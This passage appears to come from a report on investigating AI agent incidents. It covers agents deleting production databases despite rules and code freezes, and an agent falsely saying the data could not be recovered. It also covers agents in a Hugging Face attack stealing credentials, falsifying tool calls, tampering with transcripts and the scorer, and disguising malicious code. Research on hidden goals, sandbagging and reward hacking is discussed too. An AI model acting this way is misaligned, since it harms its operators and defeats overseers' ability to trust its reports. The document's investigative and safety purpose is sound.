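METR is less careful in its summary, where it writes that agents knew the attack was unethical but "joined because they believed" that helping the board's research would be broadly useful. The evidence supports a narrower claim. In the transcripts METR sampled, agents often wrote that they were outside their task. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, a classifier found 97 writing about the scorer and 21 about helping other agents.

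## Explanations the agent gives after the event

When the employee at the architecture firm finds the contracts gone, they will naturally want to ask the agent why it deleted them. The agent will answer within seconds, probably with an apology and a reason. The answer may read much like the reasoning trace from before the deletion, but it is a different kind of evidence. The model wrote the trace first, so the trace, unlike the answer, could have influenced the deletion, even if it left out the real reason.

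### What the model has to go on

The scaffold adds the employee's question to the end of the conversation and has the model continue the text. The model can read its instructions, its commands and their results, but the scaffold may have dropped or summarised the model's earlier reasoning. The model has no separate memory of the deletion.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers "7". If the game is repeated many times with the randomness in the model's output switched off until the final answer, every copy of the model is in the same state when the last question arrives, yet one may answer 7 and another 3. The copies can't have settled on different numbers beforehand, so the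 difference arose only as they answered.

A reason can arise in the same way. Even when a model always gives the same answer, the question has already changed the state it answers from. Shkolnikov accepts that models may well hold plans or beliefs before anyone asks, but argues that a later answer doesn't prove that they did.

The wording of the question matters too. "Why did you ignore the manager's note?" presupposes that the model ignored the note. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how readily models accept a false premise in a question. Fifteen models each chose the better of two texts and gave reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked them for choosing the other text and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false premise in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent.

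When the first message contained only the model's choice, without its reasons, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Three other models also did significantly worse, though six stayed close to perfect. An agent that has lost its earlier reasoning may therefore be easier to mislead about its own conduct. Pressure had a larger effect. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but pushed against it, models gave way in a median of 91.4 percent of trials. A founder who has just lost a database is likely to push harder than the experimenter did.

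Models will also explain things that never happened. In AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer opened a new conversation and complained about ChatGPT's earlier advice on planting radishes. ChatGPT had given none, but it explained the thinking behind the bad advice and promised to tailor its advice better in future.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a coding tool, deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent apologised in writing, and on 25 April the founder, Jer Crane, posted an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

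According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a setup for testing, when a login failed to match. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent replied with a list of its failings that included the line "I violated every principle I was given".

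| Statement in the reply | Record that could test it | What the public accounts show |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The conversation | Crane and Railway agree |
| Its rules forbade destructive commands | System prompt and project rules | Crane confirms that such rules existed, but the one the agent quoted is about git, a tool for tracking changes to code |
| It had not checked the volume or read Railway's documentation | Action log | Crane published the deletion command but no fuller log |
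| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning trace from before the deletion | Crane published no earlier reasoning |

Only the last statement is about what led to the command, and it is the hardest to check. The guess is plausible, since the agent was working in staging. But a model reading the same conversation afterwards could give the same explanation even if no such guess had played a part.

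The reply also leaves out most of what turned a bad command into a disaster, including the token. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also erase a database. He wrote that every Railway token carried full permissions. Railway disputes this in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which says that narrower tokens existed but the creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

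The reply also doesn't mention how Railway handled deletions. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that the 48-hour window doesn't cover the API.

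Early statements about recovery need checking, no matter who makes them. Crane mistakenly believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway kept separate copies off site, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the data. Crane's mistake was understandable, because the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface.

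The agent's focus on its own failings seems to be typical. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, a 2026 case study, asked six models to judge writers' ages, told them the correct answer, and then asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations and opened 108 of its 114 by thanking the user. The study calls this pattern "confession without correction". In a guessing task there may be little else to blame. In an incident, this habit draws readers' attention away from tokens, interfaces and backups, which engineers can fix the same week.

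### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was nine days into building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his production database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counts eleven earlier warnings in capital letters.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the user asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, which was accurate, but the question already contained the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. When asked, the agent rated the damage 95 out of 100. It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

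SaaStr's own account later repeated the claim that the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. An investigator can check the log for the empty results, which might well have led to the command. No log entry could confirm that the agent panicked, and calling it panic doesn't help investigators find a fix.

LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces posts in which Lemkin reports the agent's most damaging statement, that restoring the database was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which already listed database changes among the things a rollback restores.

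Lemkin called this a lie. Fortune (2025) reports a more careful version of his view, that the agent had either made up the answer or not known about its options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. That would make ignorance the more likely explanation, although Masad had an obvious interest in it. A record of the documents the agent could open would help settle the question, but asking the agent whether it had lied would not.

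### Which facts led to repairs

| Incident and subject | Agent's account | Established fact | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, credentials | No mention of the token | A token with access to the whole account sat in an unrelated file | Railway promised to make the choice of token clearer |
| PocketOS, permissions | It should have asked first | The API deleted volumes at once | A 48-hour delay on API deletions |
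| PocketOS, backups | No mention | Off-site copies survived but looked unavailable | A delay before backups go too |
| Replit, credentials and permissions | It had ignored the freeze | Development work and the live app used the same database | Separate databases, with the agent kept to the development one |
| Replit, backups | Recovery was impossible | Rollback worked | A required search of Replit's documentation |

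Railway's product update of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), attributes the delay to an agent's deletion of a production database. Replit's main fix is broadly similar. In *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025), a spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent could no longer change production data "under any circumstance". Replit's current customer guide, *Production databases*, explains that the agent's sessions connect to the development database automatically.

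These repairs work whatever the agent was "thinking", and the companies could have planned nearly all of them from the command, the permissions and the state of the backups. The documentation search is a partial exception. The agent's false answer showed the need for it, but only because Lemkin tested that answer.

Crane argued from the confession that rules in a system prompt can't be the only safeguard, since the agent could recite its rules after breaking them. The lesson is sound, but the prompt and the deletion command were enough to support it without the confession.

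### How well people and models explain themselves

People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead. Wu found something similar when 50 people judged pairs of AI-written answers. On some trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected as though they had picked it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91 percent of these swaps.

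Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One internal path estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

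Anthropic suggests that its model learned to explain arithmetic from text written by people but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations. Agents may likewise have learned to explain accidents from what people write. An apologetic engineer would write "I guessed instead of verifying", and the agent's model was presumably trained on many such apologies.

Models may still have some access to their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out criteria for counting a report as introspection. Among other things, the report must be accurate, and the model must not be able to infer it from its own earlier output. Most of the PocketOS confession fails the second requirement, because any careful reader of the conversation could have written it.

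In the same line of research, experimenters planted a concept directly in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. The best models succeeded only about 20 percent of the time, according to Wu. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even the successes are much evidence of introspection. They found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their internal state from odd changes to the input, which suggests that the models detected that something was unusual but not where it came from.

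However, some of a model's reports about itself do depend on what is happening inside it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed while altering a model's hidden state, and identified internal components that influenced whether the model reported a change and where. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls the results as a whole "mixed". The experiments also involved simple states that researchers had just created. It is much harder for an agent to explain why it deleted a volume, and none of these studies gives an accuracy rate for such explanations.

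### Training models to own up

An agent may also have the relevant facts and leave them out of its explanation. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a 2026 study of agents that cheated on coding tasks, found that in 34 percent of the cheating episodes the agent had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in its reasoning. The reports the agents then gave users varied widely by model, and some implied that the code met the specification.

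Training can change this. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which a model answers a factual question and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with a second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, told it to keep that goal confidential, and questioned it afterwards.

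The original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model's admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed goals and false admissions. When it had no secret goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1 percent of the time. The details were harder to get, with questioning recovering 28 to 100 percent of them depending on the task.

This result is less useful to an investigator than it looks. The secret goal was in the system prompt, so anyone with the prompt could read it. The model also reported the goal whether or not it had carried it out, and in some tasks it failed to carry it out in up to 55 percent of runs, so even an honest report of the goal doesn't establish that the model acted on it.

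Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied behaviour that comes from training rather than from a prompt. They made many copies of a model, trained a different quirk into each, and then trained a single add-on that gets any copy to describe its quirk. They tested it on 56 other models that had hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 59 percent of the time using the add-on, compared with 53 percent for the next-best method.

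One model in the study had learned to exploit the biases of an automated scorer in 52 ways. With the add-on it reported 16 of them, up from 2 without it, but it never reported that all of them were aimed at a high score. The method also produces false alarms. Admissions of underperformance appeared in 33 percent of answers from models that were secretly underperforming and in 15.8 percent of answers from similar models that weren't. If the probability of underperformance were 50 percent beforehand, one such admission would raise it to only 68 percent (33/48.8). The method requires access to the model's weights, so a deployer can't use it on a model like Claude or GPT.

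### Questioning an agent

Asking the agent is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and can point investigators to the right part of a long log. They should save the transcript first and put each question to a fresh copy, so that earlier questions don't influence later answers. The architecture firm would do better to ask "List each command that removed files, and what you had read before running it" than "Why did you ignore the note?" It should also ask about something that never happened, such as the deletion of "current", and give the agent's other admissions very little weight if it apologises for that too.

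Suppose the firm asks 20 copies of the agent why it deleted "archive". Fourteen answer that the note seemed to be about another folder, and six say the ban on asking questions was the reason. The firm now has two explanations to test, first against the trace from before the deletion and then by re-running the task with a clearer note or without the ban. The 14 matching answers don't make the first explanation 70 percent likely.

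If an agent says that data can't be recovered, someone should promptly ask the hosting company about other copies and test a restore before anyone accepts that the data is gone. The postmortem should put the agent's answer next to the question that prompted it, with wording such as "when asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed". It should not present the answer as the finding of cause, even when the agent sounds certain.

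## Using AI models to read the transcripts

The architecture firm's investigator could read the whole record of the deleted folder in a few minutes, but METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the total to roughly 10,000 novels. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 30 working years to read that much. The true total may be larger, since 10,000 novels works out at only about a million tokens per transcript.

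The three investigators had six days on site, so AI models did most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free model use and eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, equivalent to about 10,000 novels every three minutes. People could check only a small part of what the models reported. Greenblatt, the Redwood Research investigator who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after the slang word for low-quality AI output.

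### How the sweeps worked

METR's main method was the classifier sweep, in which a model searches every transcript for one kind of behaviour. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set, looking for behaviour such as attacks on Hugging Face, deception of humans and attempts to warn someone. Each sweep had four steps.

1. GPT-5.6 Sol reads each transcript one context window at a time. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.
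2. For each window, it lists the entries that best show the behaviour, explains what is happening in them, and rates their importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, reads the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It looks up the surrounding text and writes a report on how common the behaviour is, with the most striking examples.
4. The investigators read the report and check some of the passages themselves.

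Human review of the analysis agents' work was the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and METR had little time to use the final results on joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks. The investigators read many board messages and a few random stretches of transcript, but analysis agents had chosen most of the transcript passages they saw, so they were unlikely to see anything important that no agent had flagged. Greenblatt points out that each agent could take in only a tiny fraction of the data, so the agents had no overview either.

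A sweep also covers only what its prompt specifies. One of METR's early sweeps was for deception in general, and it missed the falsified tool calls. The investigators came across some while following up the sweep's results, and only then wrote a sweep for transcript tampering.

### Errors METR caught

| Task | Error |
|---|---|
| Drawing an early figure | An agent left out a large amount of data, and METR didn't notice for some time |
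| Comparing two sets of transcripts | An agent reported differences that did not exist |
| Finding falsified tool calls | Even the dedicated sweep missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board |
| Finding other ways agents communicated | The sweep missed a channel that a different sweep, on deleted messages, turned up |
| Sorting messages by project | The classifier could not reliably separate tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer, so METR merged the two |
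| Counting "trip-wire" messages, which agents set up to report on the scorer after they had finished | A text search found 351, and METR expects that most are false positives |

One of METR's tables includes a count of 351 that METR itself does not believe. The table has no warning, and the explanation comes about 40 pages later, so a reader could copy the number without knowing this.

METR expects it missed other errors. It thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. Better prompts helped somewhat.

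Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, under a label that made it look like a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the write-up might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

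METR did not see either analysis agent lie outright. But a slant like this can affect which passages people read, as well as how a summary describes them, because a model that treats an act as harmless will probably give it a low rating.

### How the definition changes the count

METR reports that at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 percent, according to a footnote. For 1,300 agents, these figures correspond to at least 260 and about 650 agents.

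The earlier estimates used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. An agent that planned to interfere with the scorer but never thought about its own transcript could count under the broad definition but not the narrow one. METR thinks the classifier applied the narrow definition too strictly, so the true figure under that definition is probably above 20 percent. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the transcripts, since METR used a smaller set on its earlier visits.

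Neither percentage means much without its definition. Investigators can find the unclear parts of a definition before the sweep by having two people apply it separately to the same 50 passages. If they disagree about whether "could the log be edited?" counts as interest, the prompt needs a rule for such remarks. Otherwise the model will apply its own rule, and the investigators won't know what it is.

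### Correcting a classifier's count

Even with a clear definition, a classifier misses some real cases and flags some false ones. Investigators can correct the total if they know how often it does each. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that it flags anyway. If *p* is the true share of transcripts with the behaviour, the share that the classifier flags, *q*, is:

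*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose, using invented rates, that a classifier has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and flags 305 of 1,000 transcripts. The true share is (0.305 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 34 percent. The classifier correctly flagged 272 of the 340 real cases and wrongly flagged 33 of the other 660 transcripts. The raw count was a little low, and about nine in ten flags were correct.

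Now suppose the same classifier looks for something that only five of the 1,000 agents did. It catches four of them and wrongly flags about 50 others. The total of about 54 is more than ten times the true number, and only about 7% of the flags are correct.

The formula still gives the correct answer, five, but only if the investigators use the exact false-positive rate. The next table shows the results if their estimate is off by one percentage point.

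| False-positive rate used | Corrected count, common behaviour (305 flags) | Corrected count, rare behaviour (54 flags) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 349 | 18 |
| 5 percent | 340 | 5 |
| 6 percent | 331 | Below zero |

False positives can make the result useless when the behaviour is rare, though they hardly matter when it is common. Even good classifiers have this problem. The detector in METR's 2025 experiments with clues wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of the runs that had not used a clue. At that rate, a sweep of 1,300 transcripts would produce about 49 flags even if no agent had done what the sweep was looking for.

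Long transcripts are also more likely to be wrongly flagged, because the classifier has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of context windows, a transcript with 20 windows has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. Investigators who count transcripts therefore need to measure error rates per transcript, preferably separately for long and short ones. Otherwise the agents that ran longest may look the worst simply because they produced more text to flag.

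When a behaviour is rare, having people read every flagged passage is better than relying on the formula. METR's search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which three to six were real. Reading the hits removes the false positives but doesn't find the cases the search missed. If the search caught only half of the real cases, the true number would be six to twelve.

Reading a few unflagged transcripts would probably not settle this. If five of the roughly 1,290 remaining transcripts showed an agent considering alerting humans, a random sample of 50 would have only about an 18 percent chance of including even one of them. METR's finding that agents "very rarely" considered this is reasonable, but the true number could be higher than its upper figure of six.

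### The reading model had taken part in the attack

METR lists its reliance on Sol, one of the two models in the attack, among its limitations: "We were not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive". It could not rule out that Sol had lied or misled it, and it worried that reading about agents working together might make Sol more likely to side with them. It saw no specific case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra said the method was "completely not robust" to a model that held back the most concerning material, though she did not think Sol had done so.

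In its defence, METR says a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. That is hard to dispute, since there were 30 years of reading to do in six days. But it doesn't justify the choice of this particular model. OpenAI's free credits were for its own models, and METR doesn't say whether it could have used another developer's.

The conflict of interest matters more for some findings than for others. A model biased in the agents' favor would be unlikely to invent the stolen credentials, the pressure on other agents to sacrifice their runs, or the falsified tool calls, but it might leave out evidence that agents tried to deceive people. METR's conclusion that they rarely did so is therefore among the findings most vulnerable to this bias. OpenAI's researchers gave it some support by reporting the same impression, though they were investigating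 their own company's models.

Favourable descriptions also need checking. METR suspects that Sol may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Sol could have done this unintentionally by accepting the agents' accounts of their own projects without checking them.

Simple text searches are less vulnerable because they don't depend on a model's judgement of each passage. METR counted messages on the board this way. But analysis agents wrote many of the search patterns, so someone still has to check that the patterns match the right text.

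### Tools and a test of their accuracy

Investigators can use existing tools such as Docent, from the research lab Transluce, which lets users ask a question in plain language about a large set of transcripts. A model searches for matches, and the tool groups them and links them to the original text. The links make flagged passages quick to check but don't reveal passages the model missed, so investigators still have to measure how often it misses them.

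*How good are slop-vestigators?*, a September 2026 benchmark, tested how well models can carry out a whole investigation. It used the logs of another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on an obscure German wiki and which human researchers had already investigated. Twelve models were given the logs and between ten minutes and two hours to write a report. An AI grader scored the reports, basing 70 percent of the score on coverage of 38 findings from the human report and 30 percent on how well the opening summary conveyed the story.

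| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4 percent |

Models usually scored higher with more time. Sol's score, for example, rose from 29 percent with ten minutes to 48.6 percent with two hours. Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Astra scored well below Sol, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to include. When the testers asked it for a longer report, its coverage rose by six percentage points.

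The benchmark mainly measures how much of the human report a model reproduces in at most 3,000 words. Neither part of the score directly counts invented findings, so a score of about 50 percent doesn't mean that half of what the model wrote was false. The evidence that the grader is reliable is fairly weak. Its scores were close to a human's in 26 of 30 cases, but the human had seen the grader's scores first.

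The benchmark is easier than a real investigation in at least one way, because each model gets a fixed set of wiki records and never has to work out that evidence is missing or ask for more. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's completeness test and the extra transcripts that followed changed the whole account of the attack.

### Making the results easier to trust

Using a model from another developer is the most direct way to address the conflict of interest, and the benchmark gives another reason to do so. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents on the wiki came from inside an AI company. The benchmark tested for loyalty by changing the logs so that the agents appeared to be Anthropic's. The OpenAI models still did worse than the others, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. This points more to a weakness the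 OpenAI models share than to loyalty, although a model might recognise the writing style of related models despite the changed names. Either way, another developer's model could have found what the OpenAI models missed.

Safety filters can interfere with an investigation. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every investigation in the benchmark, and Opus 5 handed over to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through all three of its two-hour runs. METR had similar trouble with Sol until OpenAI switched off its filters against hacking. If OpenAI wanted to use a rival's model, the rival would have to agree to do the same, and OpenAI might not want to send its raw reasoning traces to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would keep the traces in-house.

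The two models should read the same transcripts, and people should start with the passages where the models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since models from different developers are trained on much of the same text. Another developer's model may also not be impartial. In the UK institute's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders.

People can also read passages chosen at random, so that the check doesn't depend on a model's choice of passages. One person could read 300 random passages of 2,000 words in about 40 hours. If none contained a case that the sweep had missed, the investigators could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all passages contained one. That is useful for common behaviour, but transcripts as long as 10,000 novels contain about 450,000 such passages, so there could still be thousands of missed cases. Readers may also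 notice something nobody had thought to search for, as METR did with the falsified tool calls.

For rare behaviour, planted test cases are more practical. Investigators write realistic examples, hide them in copies of some transcripts, and see how many the sweep finds. If it finds 16 of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 56 to 94 percent. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test agents that audit models, with 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours.

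That estimate is accurate only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones. METR thinks its tampering sweep missed cases mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes. A test set full of agents that openly state their plan to fake a result would make the sweep look much better than it is.

The postmortem should also publish its prompts and rating rubric, and name the model it used. METR published the search patterns it used to sort board messages, but only briefly described what each sweep looked for. With the exact wording of the tampering prompts, outsiders could judge whether 20 or 50 percent was the better answer, even without the transcripts.

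## Blameless review when a model took the action

Transcripts record what agents did, but people chose the agents' permissions, prompts and training and decided how to respond to the alerts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack and let the work continue. Their reasons can't be found in any transcript, so investigators have to ask the people involved, who may worry about what will happen to them if they answer.

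### The case for blameless review

Google's chapter on postmortem culture traces blameless review to medicine and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, made the case for it to software engineers in a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Etsy asked engineers who had contributed to an outage to describe what they did, what they saw, and what they had expected and assumed, and in return promised not to punish them for what they disclosed.

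The argument has three steps.

1. Punishment suppresses reports. In the cycle Allspaw describes, managers punish an engineer for a mistake, other engineers learn to keep the details of their work to themselves, and managers then know too little to prevent the next mistake.
2. Investigators need those reports to find causes. A log shows which command an engineer ran, but often only the engineer knows what they expected it to do.
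3. Most errors made sense to the person at the time. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls this local rationality: people do what seems reasonable given their goals, their knowledge and where their attention is. An investigator who knows how the story ended can easily pick out the warning that mattered, but the person on duty saw it among many that didn't.

If this is right, dismissing the person who made the mistake achieves little. The next person will face the same conditions, and colleagues will be less willing to describe them.

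Some evidence supports the effect on reporting. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better-regarded managers had more recorded drug errors. She attributed this to nurses there being less afraid to report them. Eight units is a small sample, though, and the study did not vary how managers responded to mistakes.

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives another reason to look beyond the person nearest the accident. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines, as its specification allowed. Leveson therefore asks how each level of an organisation was supposed to keep the level below it within safe limits,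 and what information it needed to do so.

The psychologist James Reason thought a complete amnesty was neither possible nor desirable, because a small share of unsafe acts are reckless. He recommended a substitution test, in which reviewers ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. Dekker puts more weight on who decides that an act was reckless, since the same act can look reckless to a prosecutor and ordinary to a colleague. Both use "just culture" to mean an arrangement that protects honest reports while still holding people to account.

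### What carries over to an agent

The people around an agent might withhold evidence for fear of losing their jobs, though the agent itself does not. The architecture firm's log shows that the contractor told the agent not to ask questions, but it doesn't show why. Suppose the contractor added that ban because staff had complained that an earlier version of the agent asked them to confirm every file it moved. If the firm threatens to end the contract, the contractor may say only that the wording was standard. The firm would then delete the ban, the constant questions would return, and someone would soon put the ban back.

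A model penalised during training for incriminating reasoning may learn to hide it. Investigators then lose evidence much as they do when people fear punishment, although the penalty changes the model directly. OpenAI's action plan includes wider use of reward models, which score another model's behaviour during training, to discourage misaligned behaviour. The plan doesn't specify whether the reward models will read reasoning traces. If they do, OpenAI may learn less from the traces after its next incident.

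Looking for what made an action seem reasonable works for agents too, and in one respect it works better than for people, because a complete transcript contains the exact text the model had to go on. For example, the Hugging Face agents' false belief about the scorer explains their days of effort, though it doesn't make the attack acceptable. Google's assumption that everyone meant well is harder to apply to these agents, since many had written that the attack was outside their task.

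Reason's substitution test is easier to apply to models than to people, because investigators can put another model in the same situation. In the re-runs of the UK institute's worst case, Mythos 5 continued the attack unless explicitly told not to, while Opus 5.5 never continued it. Unless the whole difference arose because Opus 5.5 suspected it was being tested, something specific to Mythos 5, presumably from its training, contributed to the attack.

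### Stopping at the model, or at the settings

Dekker and others warn against "human error" as a finding because it tends to end an inquiry just as the inquiry becomes useful. "The model was misaligned" can do the same, since it means only that the model did not act as its developer intended, which investigators already knew when they began.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents happened to coincide. Its report also looks for the origins of the behaviour in training. But "outlier" makes these conditions sound more unusual than they were. OpenAI trained the model to be persistent, and admits that it is hard to make sure every training task can be solved as intended. In May, agents had already responded to broken tasks by leaving each other notes.

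Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of treating something the model has learned as a faulty setting. OpenAI's repairs in early July are an example. Less than 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents had found another way onto the internet, and they started a new message board the same day. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while the old board and internet route were available. The repairs closed particular routes but did not address the model's tendency to look for others.

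Changing a model can be a remedy where retraining one engineer is not, because the change reaches every copy. Withdrawing a model achieves less if the developer trains its successors in the same way. OpenAI had shut down nearly all use of the research model's family by 23 July, but the third model involved in the attack on OpenAI's own systems came from the same family as the later Astra. The third model's agents relied on what earlier agents had left behind, so it is unclear whether they would have begun such an attack without that help.

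### A framework for sorting causes

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework with three kinds of factors, covering both the model and its surroundings. They cite the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System as a precedent. The aviation industry uses that system to sort causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

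| Factor | What it covers | Example they give |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. Several changes that had looked good separately may have combined badly. |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | A customer support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from seeing the customer's orders. |
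| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | A model complies with a harmful request because it doesn't recognise it in an encoded form. |

Cognitive errors are the causes nearest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues define them by what the agent visibly does or writes, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. The four cognitive functions help reviewers distinguish between explanations that fit the same action log. They would apply to the folder case as follows.

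| Function | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Observation | The agent overlooked the office manager's note |
| Understanding | It took the note to be about another folder |
| Decision-making | It understood the note but gave more weight to the ban on questions |
| Action | It had settled on "archive-old" and entered the wrong name |

Each cause would leave the same deletion in the log but require a different fix. For example, rewriting the ban would not help if the agent had overlooked the note.

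The categories can overlap. For example, a reward that encodes the wrong goal is part of the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a fix. That rule is sensible when several teams are involved and each would rather assign the fault to another.

They also recommend which records to put in an incident report and which to keep for investigators who ask.

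| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that contain nothing sensitive | Full inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, settings that reveal nothing sensitive | Training methods and data, evaluation results, and a history of changes to the model and scaffold |
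| Tools | What each tool is, what it lets the agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, what errors came up, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Developers should keep full logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation needs more time. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage when mistakes are more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. For serious incidents, they also want developers to be able to give investigators secure access to the original model and scaffold.

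Investigators can use the framework to identify possible causes, but they still have to test them. Ezell and colleagues could not do this for EchoLeak because they had only public information. They also warn that the list of factors is incomplete, that developers would adopt the recommendations voluntarily, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive.

A more serious gap for a case like Hugging Face is that the agent framework has no category for what people do while an agent is running, including who watches it, who receives an alert, and who can stop it. The aviation system, by contrast, has levels for supervision and for the organisation.

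### The causes of the Hugging Face attack, sorted

The last row of this table borrows the two missing levels from aviation.

| Category | Contributing cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System: learning | Rewards for cheating and for getting around a task's limits | OpenAI's review of past training, which nobody outside has checked |
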